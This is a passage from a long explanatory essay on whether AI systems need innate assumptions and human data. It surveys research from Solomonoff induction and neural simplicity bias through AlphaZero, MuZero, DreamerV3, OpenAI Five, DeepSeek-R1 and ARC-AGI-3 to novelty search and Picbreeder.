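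Recent theory has not removed the problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the point that a bad universal prior can keep AIXI from ever learning to act optimally. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) analyses a learner that averages over languages, using a prior over universal machines. If that prior includes every universal machine, the result is the same class of priors as Solomonoff's. Averaging therefore only moves the choice from the language to the weights given to each language.

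### Neural networks prefer simple functions

Nobody can run Solomonoff's method, but ordinary neural networks have a similar bias towards simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues measured how likely the language model GPT-3 was to produce sequences of numbers such as 0, 3, 8, 15, which comes from the formula (2 + i) × i for i = 0, 1, 2, 3. The probability fell exponentially as the shortest formula for a sequence got longer. The largest version of the model had a stronger bias towards simple sequences than much smaller versions.

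GPT-3 might have picked up this preference from human text, so they also tested an earlier design, GPT-2, with random starting values and no training. They used it to generate 100,000 strings of 100 symbols each. On average, these were simpler than strings of coin flips, and trained versions of GPT-2 preferred simple strings more strongly. In a test with shorter strings, the untrained networks could predict the next symbol when the string was simple. A network therefore has substantial assumptions even before training.

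The preference also helps on data that the network was not designed for. Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data, on airline delays for example, and turned each row into a picture with one pixel for each column. Convolutional networks predicted the labels well from these pictures, even though convolution looks for local patterns and the neighbouring pixels had no special connection. A mathematical bound based only on the simplicity of what the networks had learned accounted for most of their success.

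In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Chris Mingard and colleagues weakened networks' preference for simple functions by changing the spread of their random starting values. The altered networks generalised worse when the function they had to learn was simple. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Damien Teney and colleagues found several kinds of task, including some with tables of data, where networks did better with a component that favours more complex functions. On images, the usual preference for simplicity was already close to the best they could find. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that a transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each input, so there are many short algorithms that would generalise well but that it cannot carry out. Its simplicity bias therefore only partly matches Solomonoff's. The bias is useful for a broad range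 of tasks, but it is still an assumption about the world.

### The genome and the brain's wiring

Animals provide a separate test, because the size of a genome limits how much knowledge a newborn can start with. Zador (2019) calculated this limit for humans in *A critique of pure learning*. The human genome has about 3 billion nucleotides. At 2 bits each, they hold at most 6 billion bits, less than a gigabyte. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each. Identifying the neuron at the end of one connection takes log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits, so a list of all 10¹⁴ connections would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

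The genome must therefore contain rules for wiring a brain, not a complete diagram. Newborns still aren't blank, because short rules can specify a great deal. Zador describes deer mice that grew up with foster mothers of another species and still dug burrows like those of their biological parents. Rat pups form a mental map the first time they explore outside the nest. Their ability to make maps is innate, but they learn the contents of each map from experience.

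Zador also explains why evolution would favour such a start. All else being equal, a species born with 98% of its adult ability will outcompete one that is born with 50% and needs a month to learn the rest. Learning is worth the delay when the environment changes too fast for evolution to keep up. For example, a fruit-eating animal might be born with a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local fruit trees are.

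Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested whether a small "genome" could pass on a working skill to a much larger network. Their method, which Zador helped to develop, repeats three steps:

1. The large network trains briefly on a task, such as reading handwritten digits.
2. A far smaller network, the genome, learns to reproduce the large network's connections. It takes in the labels of two neurons and gives the strength of the connection between them.
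3. The genome generates a new large network, which starts the next round.

They then measured how well the generated network did before any training of its own:

| Task | Genome's size relative to the network | Accuracy before training | Accuracy of a fully trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322 times smaller | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038 times smaller | 79% | 98% |
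| Small colour photographs | 92 times smaller | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would give 10% on both tasks, so a small genome can carry a lot of skill. That skill was often quite specific. On the photographs, the generated networks had a head start, but they then learned no faster than a network that had started from random values and reached the same level. A genome for digits slightly slowed learning on a new task, recognising clothes. A genome for photographs was much more useful for reading house numbers, although the benefit came from the early layers of the network and the last two layers were a hindrance. The genomes also had an advantage that real genomes lack, because each new one copied what the previous network had learned during its lifetime.

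Zador, unlike Marcus, largely accepts that evolution is a form of learning. He compares it to a reinforcement algorithm whose reward is the number of offspring, and suggests that engineers might as well call their training "supervised evolution", since it has to replace both evolution and what an animal learns in its lifetime. On this view, people who compare an untrained network with a newborn overlook how much evolution has already given the newborn. Whether evolution counts as learning matters less than how much experience it required, which by Zador's account was the lives of countless quadrillions of animals. A blank learner could repeat all of that in principle, but trying would be hopeless in practice, so it matters how much of what evolution provides a general learner can replace with one lifetime of experience.

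### A child's view of the world

If children need innate core knowledge of objects and space to make sense of what they see, a general network should learn little from a child's visual experience. In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2023) tested this by training networks on video from cameras worn on the heads of three young children. The longest set was 194 hours from one child, recorded between the ages of 6 and 30 months.

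Most of Orhan and Lake's networks were vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and learn which patches to relate to one another. These networks started with no information about which patches were adjacent. The training video had no labels. The best method altered each frame in several ways, such as by cropping it or changing its colours, and trained the network to produce similar outputs for the altered versions. Orhan and Lake then froze the network and tested it on nine tasks, such as recognising objects and places. For most of these, they trained one simple extra layer on labelled pictures.

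On average, the network trained on one child's video scored 70% as high as a network of the same design trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of roughly 1.3 million photographs. An untrained network reached 19%. Networks trained on the other two children's videos reached 67% and 65%, so the finding doesn't depend on one unusual family. The networks were weaker at separating objects from their backgrounds. When a related network had to complete the lower half of a picture, it usually got colours and rough outlines right but could not draw convincing legs on a dog.

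Wai Keen Vong and colleagues, including Orhan and Lake, added language in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024). They trained a network on 61 hours of video from one child and transcripts of what people said to the child. Given a word and four pictures, the network chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

These results weaken the case for innate knowledge of objects but do not refute it. The video from all three children adds up to only about 40 days of waking life, and Orhan and Lake expect that more would help by an unknown amount. However, the network benefited from the children's choices about where to go and what to look at, which were perhaps guided by innate habits. Cropping and recolouring also build in the assumption that an object is still the same thing in a different light or when part of it is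 out of view.

### Newborn chicks and vision models

Researchers can control everything a chick sees, which they cannot do with a child. In an experiment by Justin Wood, chicks hatched in darkness and then spent a week alone in a chamber where screens showed a single object turning through 60 degrees. In the second week, one screen showed that object from a new angle and another showed an unfamiliar object. The chicks spent more time with the familiar object for all 11 new ranges of viewpoint. Recognizing an object from a new angle is difficult because a new angle can change the image more than a new object does.

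In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) built a virtual copy of the chamber. They recorded 80,000 images as a simulated chick moved around in it, and trained vision transformers on them. The main training objective was to give similar descriptions to images less than a third of a second apart, and different descriptions to the rest. This trains the network to group successive views of a turning object together.

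All of these networks matched or beat the chicks on the main test, but they had help that the chicks did not. The researchers trained a final layer on labelled images of both objects from 11 of the 12 viewpoint ranges, then tested it on the twelfth. In a fairer version, they used labelled images from only one range and tested on the other 11, and the transformers did about as well as the chicks. Performance was still better than chance in a version with no labels.

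Pandey and colleagues also question the common belief that transformers need far more data than animals. If a chick sleeps half the time and its brain learns from a new image every tenth of a second, the chick receives about 430,000 images on its first day. The transformers trained on fewer than a fifth as many different images, although they trained on each one 100 times. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* found a similar match between 35 chicks and several kinds of network.

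The experiment shows that a learner with no built-in knowledge of objects can acquire this ability from very limited experience. It doesn't show that chicks acquire it in the same way. Chicks instinctively stay close to the first object they see, an instinct the networks did not need. Their vision is also better prepared for some kinds of input than others. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* reports that chicks recognised objects that had surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects.

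### Measuring the assumptions

Every learner in these experiments had assumptions, even the most nearly blank ones. The remaining question is how weak those assumptions can be and how many different worlds they can suit.

One way to measure a learner's assumptions is by the length of their description. Goldblum and colleagues note that the code for a nearly state-of-the-art vision network fits into 280 characters, or 2,240 bits at 8 bits per character. Choosing among existing designs takes even less information, since picking one of 100 million conveys only about 27 bits. They calculate that someone who chose by testing every design on 20,000 examples could expect the chosen design's score on new data to be within 3.4 percentage points of its score on those examples, with a probability above 99%. But the 280 characters work only with a large software library that already contains convolution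 and training methods, so the count depends on the language, just as Solomonoff's prior does. A learner with a short description can also be very narrow. The genome for reading digits had fewer than 2,000 adjustable numbers, and it hurt performance on clothes.

Measuring how much experience an assumption saves would be more informative. In the virtual chick chamber, convolutional networks did 7.3% better than transformers trained with the same objective on the same 80,000 images, probably because their design builds in the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together. Pandey and colleagues did not train on more images than that, so we don't know how many the transformers would need to catch up. If they needed 160,000, convolution would save 80,000 images in that chamber.

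Researchers could then repeat the comparison in very different worlds, such as one where objects jump instead of turning, or one that scrambles the pixels. A general assumption would reduce the experience a learner needs in most of these worlds, while a specific one would help in some and hurt in others. If a modest amount of extra experience could replace most specific assumptions, Sutton would be right that designers can leave them out. If replacing some of them took more experience than any realistic lifetime allows, Marcus would have the better case for building those in.

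## How far have systems got without human data?

A learner needs some assumptions, but it may not need any examples from people. The best evidence comes from programs that DeepMind and OpenAI trained to play games between 2015 and 2023. The leading systems of 2026 start from human text instead, but supporters of learning from experience still cite these programs. Each program did without something that earlier ones had needed, but still relied on its designers for a good deal.

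### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

The first AlphaGo began by learning to imitate human moves. Its designers trained one network on 100,000 games by top amateurs, according to Quanta Magazine (2017), and then improved it by having it play against itself. They trained a second network to predict the winner from a position. During a game, the program combined the two in a Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead through possible continuations and concentrates on moves that the first network gives a high probability or that have led to good positions so far. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016.

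Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how it learned:

1. A single network with random starting values takes in the stones on the board. It gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win.
2. Before each move, the tree search runs 1,600 simulations with the network's help. The moves it settles on are usually much stronger than the network's own first suggestions.
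3. The program plays a whole game against itself in this way, and the rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its suggestions come closer to the search's choices, and its estimates closer to the actual result.
5. The better network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

The search supplies better moves for the network to copy, as human experts did for the first AlphaGo. After training for three days on 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. That version had trained for several months.

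That score makes human data look worse than it was, because the two programs also had different network designs. Silver and colleagues measured the effect of design by training several networks on the same set of games. A newer type of network added more than 600 points on the Elo scale, where a player with a 200-point lead wins about 75% of the time. Merging the two networks into one added about 600 more.

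Two other comparisons are fairer. The team trained a network of the new design to imitate human moves. This network predicted human moves more accurately than the self-taught program and was stronger at first, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours. A larger AlphaGo Zero that trained for 40 days also played AlphaGo Master, which had the same algorithm and type of network but used human games and hand-designed inputs. AlphaGo Master had won 60 out of 60 games against leading professionals, but it lost to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11. Human data seems to have held these programs back, though by less than the first match suggests.

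AlphaGo Zero also learned in a different order from people. Beginners learn early about "ladders", a long chase across the board, but AlphaGo Zero learned to handle them only late in its training. It also rediscovered standard corner sequences, then played previously unknown variations more often.

AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, or Japanese chess. Its designers stopped using the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its value, and kept nearly all settings the same across the three games. In chess, it overtook Stockfish, a world-champion program, after four hours of training. It then won 28 games of a 100-game match and drew the other 72. It played many games in those four hours of training because Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialised processors to generate them. They also trained a separate copy for each game, so the copy that played chess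 could not play Go.

### Marcus's audit and MuZero

In the 2018 paper that contains his formula for cognition, Marcus listed what designers had built into these programs, including the tree search, the convolutional layers, the structure of the board, the rules and, for AlphaGo Zero, the symmetries of Go. He noted that leaving out the symmetries for chess was presumably also a decision based on human knowledge. Several members of the team, including Fan Hui, knew Go very well. Marcus concluded that the programs showed "the power of building in the right stuff to begin with", which is nearly the opposite of what DeepMind had claimed.

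AlphaGo Zero's results support him on the importance of search. When the program played the move its network rated highest, without looking ahead, its rating was 3,055. With search, which its designers built in instead of having it learn, its rating was 5,185.

Marcus thought an earlier DeepMind system for Atari video games came closer to a blank slate. It received only the pixels, the score and the possible joystick moves, and had no rules or tree search. He expected that a single system for both board games and Atari would need more built-in machinery than either system had. He also objected that AlphaZero could not learn the rules of a new game, which people do quickly.

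*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepMind's next program, MuZero, which learns its own substitute for the rules. When AlphaZero considers moving a knight, a human-written simulator works out the new position. MuZero instead turns the current position into a list of numbers. A learned function takes this list and a possible move, and produces a new list and a predicted reward. Another function uses the new list to estimate which moves are promising and who will win. The search can then look many moves ahead without a simulator. Training only requires the predictions of moves, rewards and results to be accurate, so the lists don't have to describe the board.

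MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and did slightly better at Go. It also set a record for average performance across 57 Atari games. Marcus's expectation was largely wrong, since one algorithm learned both board games and Atari games and was given less information about the rules than AlphaZero.

MuZero still has much of what he listed, however, including a built-in tree search and convolutional layers. It also receives the legal moves for the actual position, though not for the positions within its search. Its designers gave the chess version the last 100 positions as input, instead of AlphaZero's eight, so that it could predict draws. They probably chose this number from their knowledge of the rules, since chess players can claim a draw after fifty moves each (100 in total) without a capture or a pawn move.

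Marcus's audit is a good argument against calling these programs blank. It is a weaker argument against Sutton's position, because Sutton counts search among the general methods that designers should supply. Marcus and Sutton disagree over whether other abilities will need their own dedicated mechanisms, and results from board games can't show which of them is right.

### Diamonds in Minecraft

Minecraft is a harder test because every game takes place in a new, randomly generated 3D world. To find a diamond, a player has to gather wood, make better and better tools, and dig deep underground. Experienced players need about 20 minutes. OpenAI's VPT found one in 2022, after imitating recordings of people the company had paid to play.

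Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, did it without human recordings. Their agent, DreamerV3, has three parts that learn together:

- The world model compresses what the agent sees into a short code. It learns to predict the next code, the reward, and whether the game will continue.
- The critic estimates how much reward will follow from each situation.
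- The actor chooses actions, and learns to prefer those that lead to situations the critic rates highly.

The actor and critic practise inside the world model. Starting from a situation in the agent's memory, they play out about 15 imagined steps and learn from the predicted results. Hafner and colleagues used the same settings for more than 150 tasks, from Atari games to simulated robots. They also found that the agent depended mostly on learning to reconstruct what it had seen, and much less on learning to predict reward. It therefore learned how its world looked and behaved mostly from an objective that was not tied to any task.

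In Minecraft, people had nevertheless specified the steps towards the diamond. The agent earned 1 point the first time in each game that it obtained each of 12 items, from a log, a plank and a stick up to an iron pickaxe and a diamond, so it didn't have to discover for itself that wood was worth collecting. Its inputs included exact counts of what it was carrying, and it could craft an item with a single action. Hafner and colleagues also used a special setting for breaking blocks, because an agent that acts partly at random rarely holds a key down long enough to break one.

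All ten trained agents found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, and none of the other methods tested found any. But even at the end of training, the agents found a diamond in only 0.4% of games. The result shows that a general learner can reach a distant goal without human examples when it is rewarded for intermediate steps, but not that it would have succeeded with a reward for the diamond alone.

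Later work in the same line returned to learning from recordings. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes Dreamer 4, which learned from recorded play how to obtain diamonds, without acting in the real game during training. It clearly outperformed a version of VPT that had also learned only from recordings, and used a hundredth of the data.

### OpenAI Five and the reward for winning

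OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. A match lasts about 45 minutes and requires around 20,000 decisions from each player, compared with about 150 moves in a game of Go. Players can't see most of the map. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the system learned by self-play over ten months and then beat the world champions two games to none. It also won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public.

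OpenAI Five did not imitate human games, but its reward contained a lot of human knowledge. Destroying the enemy base was worth 5 points, and team members who knew Dota added rewards and penalties for 20 other things, such as gaining gold, damaging towers and dying. Hand-written scripts bought the items and set the order in which each hero's abilities improved. The system received about 16,000 numbers describing the state of the game instead of the picture on the screen. It could play only 17 of the 117 heroes.

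To test how much the extra rewards mattered, OpenAI first trained an earlier bot for one-on-one matches with rewards only for winning. OpenAI (2018) reports that training was about ten times slower. The bot reached the level of semi-professional players but not that of the best version. Berner and colleagues later ran a small version of the test with full teams. On their rating scale, random play scores 0, a scripted bot about 105 and the system that beat the champions 254. The team that learned only from winning and losing reached 155, but it needed far more experience than one with the extra rewards.

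An accidental finding suggests that some of the detailed rewards were unnecessary. OpenAI had taught the one-on-one bot "creep blocking", a way of slowing down its own side's minor troops, with a special reward. A researcher then left a two-on-two version training without that reward while he was on holiday, and returned to find that it had learned creep blocking anyway. In these tests, human guidance mostly saved time. The test with full teams was too small to show whether rewarding only wins would eventually have produced a champion.

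The table sets out what each program was given.

| Program | Human examples | Rules | Built-in structure | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 100,000 amateur games | All | Two convolutional networks, tree search | Result of the game |
| AlphaGo Zero | None | All | One convolutional network, tree search, symmetries of the board | Result of the game |
| AlphaZero | None | All | As above, without the symmetries | Result of the game |
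| MuZero | None | Legal moves in the current position | Convolutional networks, tree search | Result of the game, or Atari score |
| DreamerV3 in Minecraft | None | None, but simplified crafting and digging | World model, actor and critic | 12 milestones, small amounts for health |
| OpenAI Five | Statistics on which items people buy | None, but filters for unavailable actions | Network shaped around heroes, items and abilities; scripts | Winning and 20 other events |

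### Why the method mostly stayed in games

These successes did not spread far beyond games. Exceptions include MuZero's use in video compression, which *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) cites. But video compression resembles a game in that a computer can easily try a setting and measure the result at once.

Most practical problems have no fast and accurate simulator. The Queensland Brain Institute's *Google AlphaGo Zero masters the game in three days* makes this point by contrasting Go, which has fixed rules, with the messiness of ordinary life. AlphaGo Zero needed 4.9 million games. If each game were an hour-long chemistry experiment, a single laboratory running them one at a time would need about 560 years.

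Schrittwieser and colleagues hoped that MuZero would help with robotics and industrial control, because it can plan without a simulator. But it still has to gather experience to learn its model. Its main Atari version used 20 billion frames per game, which would take over ten years to play at normal speed. A robot can't practise for that long, and it would break things while it was learning.

Rewards are also less clear outside games. The rules of Go determine who wins, but no such rules determine whether a lesson was good or a business plan was sound. Some of these outcomes can eventually be measured, as Silver and Sutton propose, but a business plan might take years to produce a profit or a loss.

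Exploration may be the most basic obstacle. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, with 10 possible actions at each step, and only one sequence of actions earns a reward. There are 10²⁰ sequences, so an agent that acts at random needs about 10²⁰ tries on average to succeed once. At a billion tries per second, that would take more than 3,000 years. Until then every try scores 0, so the agent can't learn from the scores which actions are better.

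A designer can make this task much easier with milestones. Suppose the agent gets a reward after every five correct steps and can reliably repeat what it has learned. Each group of five steps then takes about 100,000 tries, so all four groups take about 400,000. The 12 items in Minecraft served the same purpose.

Self-play makes milestones less necessary in games with two sides. When two beginners move at random, one of them usually still wins, so nearly every game provides some information. The opponent also improves along with the program. An agent playing alone has neither advantage. The Atari games Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall are known for giving rewards only after long sequences of correct actions. In the scores Hafner and colleagues list, MuZero got 0 on both games after 200 million frames, and DreamerV3 got 1,852 on the first and 0 on the second. A human player got 4,753 and 6,464.

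Knowledge from people can also reduce how much an agent has to explore. Suppose an agent has learned enough from human examples to choose the right action 80% of the time at each of the 20 steps. It will complete the whole sequence about once in 87 tries (0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%). That is often enough for it to learn from the reward, even though the reward is as rare as before among all possible sequences.

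### From human examples to experience

Later systems combined human data with reinforcement learning. Silver and Sutton's main example in their 2025 essay is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language so that software can check every step. They say it started from about 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years, then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning. In 2024, AlphaProof and a companion program for geometry solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal.

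Mathematics shares some of Go's advantages because a proof checker can determine quickly and with certainty whether a proof is correct. But a random string of symbols almost never proves anything, so an untrained system would hardly ever get a reward. AlphaProof started from the human proofs and then produced a thousand times as many of its own. We can't tell from these figures whether it could have started without the human ones. People also wrote most of the problems it practised on, and a language model translated them into the formal language.

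*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used a similar approach to train a model, R1-Zero, to reason in ordinary language. This stage of training used no worked examples. The model received rewards for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format. Its accuracy on a single try at a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. It also began to write longer chains of thought and to go back over its steps.

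"Zero" means something different here, because AlphaGo Zero's network began with random values, whereas R1-Zero began as a language model already trained on trillions of tokens, including a great deal of mathematics. R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek added some worked examples when it trained the version meant for users.

R1-Zero led to a dispute over what reinforcement learning contributes. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after this kind of training. They gave each model many attempts at every problem and counted the problem as solved if at least one attempt was right. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when given enough attempts, often hundreds.

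A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose a test has two problems. The original model solves the first 50% of the time and the second 2% of the time. Training raises the first figure to 90% but lowers the second to 0. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 26% to 45%. With 256 attempts, the original model solves the first problem almost certainly, and the second with a probability of

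1 − 0.98²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.994

Its average is therefore above 99%, while the trained model stays at 50%. Training made the model more reliable on one problem but left it unable to solve the other. Yue and colleagues concluded that current methods mainly help a model find solutions it could already produce, and don't give it new ways of reasoning.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), Wen, Liu and colleagues replied that a model given hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. When they counted an answer only if the reasoning was also correct, the trained models kept an advantage over the original models even with many attempts. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a model for longer and on a wider range of tasks. It learned to solve some problems that the original model could not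 solve in any number of attempts.

Part of the disagreement is about what it means to have an ability. A language model gives almost every possible text some probability above zero, so in a sense it can already produce any proof. But if it would write a particular proof only once in 10²⁰ attempts, nobody would say it can prove the theorem. Training that raised this to one in two would, in practice, have added an ability. Yue and colleagues studied solutions that appear within a few hundred attempts. Their results are good evidence that the training they studied relied heavily on what the models had learned from people, but not that reinforcement learning can never go further. AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and became very strong at Go by similar means, although its search constantly gave it better moves than its network would have chosen alone.

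### A flat Earth and unfamiliar games

In an April 2026 interview with WIRED, *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, Silver gives a new example of how human data might limit a system. He imagines releasing a language model in a world where everyone believes the Earth is flat. Unless the model could interact with the real world, he says, it would go on believing this too. He and Sutton made a similar argument earlier about agents trained on the thoughts of people 5,000 years ago.

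The History LLMs project, led from the University of Zurich, has run something close to this experiment by training language models only on text from before certain dates, the earliest of which is 1913. The researchers warn that these models reproduce the racism and misogyny of their sources. Silver would predict this, and the models are meant to reproduce the views of their sources so that researchers can study how people thought at the time.

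It is a weak test of whether such a model could correct its sources. Old texts contain observations as well as opinions. People who thought the Earth was flat could still have recorded that ships disappear over the horizon from the bottom up, or that the Earth's shadow on the Moon is always round. A system that reasoned well about those records might conclude that the writers were wrong. To test this, researchers could train a model on text from before 1905, give it the measurements that puzzled physicists then, and see whether it produced anything like relativity. Failure would be hard to interpret if the model was small, because a small model trained on modern text might also fail at comparable problems.

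Silver's example is also about a model that cannot interact with anything, whereas many current systems are later trained on tasks with checkable results. For those systems, it is more useful to ask whether starting with human data makes it difficult to learn from new experience.

ARC-AGI-3, the third version of Chollet's puzzle test, consists of small games with no instructions or stated goals. A player has to work out by trial and error what the controls do and what counts as winning, and then win. When the test launched in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve all the games, while the leading AI models scored under 1%. At the time, this looked like strong support for the view that models trained on human text can't learn much from their own experience.

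The scores changed within eight months. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%. Both began from human data, so starting that way does not prevent a system from exploring an unfamiliar game and working out its goal. It may well help, because someone who has read about keys, doors and mazes can make better guesses about a new game than an agent that presses buttons at random.

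The test provides less evidence about whether human data limits systems beyond human performance. People designed the games so that people could solve them, so a high score shows that a model has caught up with human players, not that it has discovered something they couldn't. The scores also don't show how much the models had practised on similar games beforehand, which matters under Chollet's own definition of intelligence. Designers still made a large difference, too. Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, almost 30 percentage points more than with the standard one.

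## Does a fixed objective stop a system finding things?

AlphaGo Zero's only objective was to win, yet it found new variations on standard corner sequences, so a fixed objective does not rule out all discovery. Stanley, Lehman and Clune's objection concerns goals far beyond what a system can already do. Testing it requires separating the question, the score and the method, since a designer can fix one of these and leave the others open. For a robot in a maze, the question might be whether it can reach the exit. The score might be its distance from the exit, which ranks robots that have not got there yet. The method is how the robot searches, such as by following the left-hand wall.

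### Novelty search in mazes

Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with ordinary selection in two mazes. Each simulated robot had six sensors that measured the distance to obstacles and four that detected the direction of the exit, and a small neural network turned their readings into movements. The networks came from NEAT, an evolutionary algorithm that starts with very simple networks and occasionally adds a neuron or a connection. Ordinary selection favored robots that finished close to the exit, while novelty search favored robots that finished far from where others had finished. A third version gave every robot a random score. Each run could test up to 250,000 robots.

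Both mazes had dead ends near the exit. In the hard one, a robot also had to pass through areas much further from the exit before reaching it. In 2011 the two researchers added a version of the hard maze without two of its outer walls. The table gives the number of runs in which a robot reached the exit.

| Maze | Selection for novelty | Selection for closeness to the exit | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
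| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

In the hard maze, selecting robots by closeness to the exit worked no better than selecting them at random. In the medium maze, novelty search and selection by closeness both always succeeded, but novelty search needed about 18,000 robots on average and selection by closeness about 56,000. Novelty search also did better when the same researchers evolved controllers for a two-legged robot. The robots it produced walked 4.04 metres on average in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 metres for those selected by distance walked.

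The last row of the table shows a case where novelty search fails. Without the outer walls, a robot can always finish somewhere new by wandering further into the open, without learning anything about the maze. But a larger space of behaviours is not always a problem. In another test, the researchers described each robot by 200 positions along its path instead of only its last one, and the hard maze became no harder to solve. They think this is because NEAT tries simple networks first, and aimless, chaotic paths usually need complicated ones. Novelty search seems to work less well when the easiest ways to behave differently are useless, which depends on both the environment and how the designer describes behaviour.

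### Breeding pictures without a target

The researchers built dead ends into the mazes in their experiments, but nobody deliberately built any into Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Visitors chose one or more of 15 pictures as parents, and the site produced variations on them. A small network, evolved with NEAT, generated each picture by taking in the position of a pixel and giving its brightness or colour. Visitors could also continue from pictures that other people had published. The site as a whole had no target, and visitors who tried to breed a particular thing, such as a butterfly, usually failed.

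Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tried to evolve six of these pictures again, this time as targets. They used the site's algorithm but replaced the visitor with a formula that measured how closely a picture matched the target. They made 20 attempts at each target, each lasting up to 30,000 generations of 150 pictures.

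| Picture | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful attempts (of 20) | Connections in the original network | Connections in the re-evolved networks (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 7 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | 12 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | 75 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | 57 | – |

The skull had first appeared after 74 generations of 15 pictures, about 1,100 in all. Each failed attempt to reproduce it went through 4.5 million pictures. The skull's ancestors included pictures that looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and a search that selected pictures for their resemblance to a skull would discard all of them. Woolley and Stanley point out that with a more accurate measure of resemblance, the search would only discard them more reliably.

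Even the successful attempts produced much larger networks than the originals. The formula raised the score whenever a small patch came to look more like the target, so the search added one piece after another and never found the simple rule behind the whole picture.

The comparison favours Picbreeder in one respect, because Woolley and Stanley chose targets that the site had already found. Picbreeder produced that skull once, and they say that even a person would find it virtually impossible to breed it again from scratch. The site was good at producing interesting pictures, but the automated search had to produce a particular one, which is harder. The visitors had also spent a lifetime looking at faces and animals, so human knowledge guided their search even though it had no target.

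### Fractured representations

The oversized networks suggest that a system might reach its objective but still organise what it has learned badly. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* by training a new network to draw the skull. They used gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts every connection slightly to reduce the error. This worked almost perfectly once they had rearranged the original network's wiring into regular layers. Another method, which also used a score based on pixels, had failed in all 20 attempts.

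The two networks draw the same skull in different ways. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer, and separate neurons control the overall shape, the eyes and the mouth. Changing a single connection can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the network trained by gradient descent, the two sides match only in the final picture, and changing any connection produces a meaningless distortion. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network draws the two halves separately when it could have used the same knowledge for both, and entangled because features that ought to vary independently affect each other.

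Kumar and colleagues suspect that the order of learning matters. Picbreeder's visitors found symmetry, and then something like a face, long before anyone saw a skull. But the cause could also be that NEAT builds networks up from very simple ones, and the researchers don't settle the question.

A network that draws one picture is very different from a language model, and there are only hints that language models also have fractured representations. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but answered 10 every time it was asked to add 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake, but it could still have a fractured representation, because a network with one can give the right answers, as the skull example shows.

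*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer test by looking inside large networks. The researchers gave 13 language models the same sums in digits and in words. Median accuracy was 87.4% for digits, 36.4% for English words and 6.8% for Italian words. For each format, they then identified the 1% of units that contributed most to a model's answers. Of the units in either the digit set or the English set, an average of 14.5% were in both. At that rate, two sets of 1,000 units would share about 253, compared with about 10 by chance. The models therefore reused some units across formats, but about three quarters of the most important units differed. Models with more overlap did better on the English sums.

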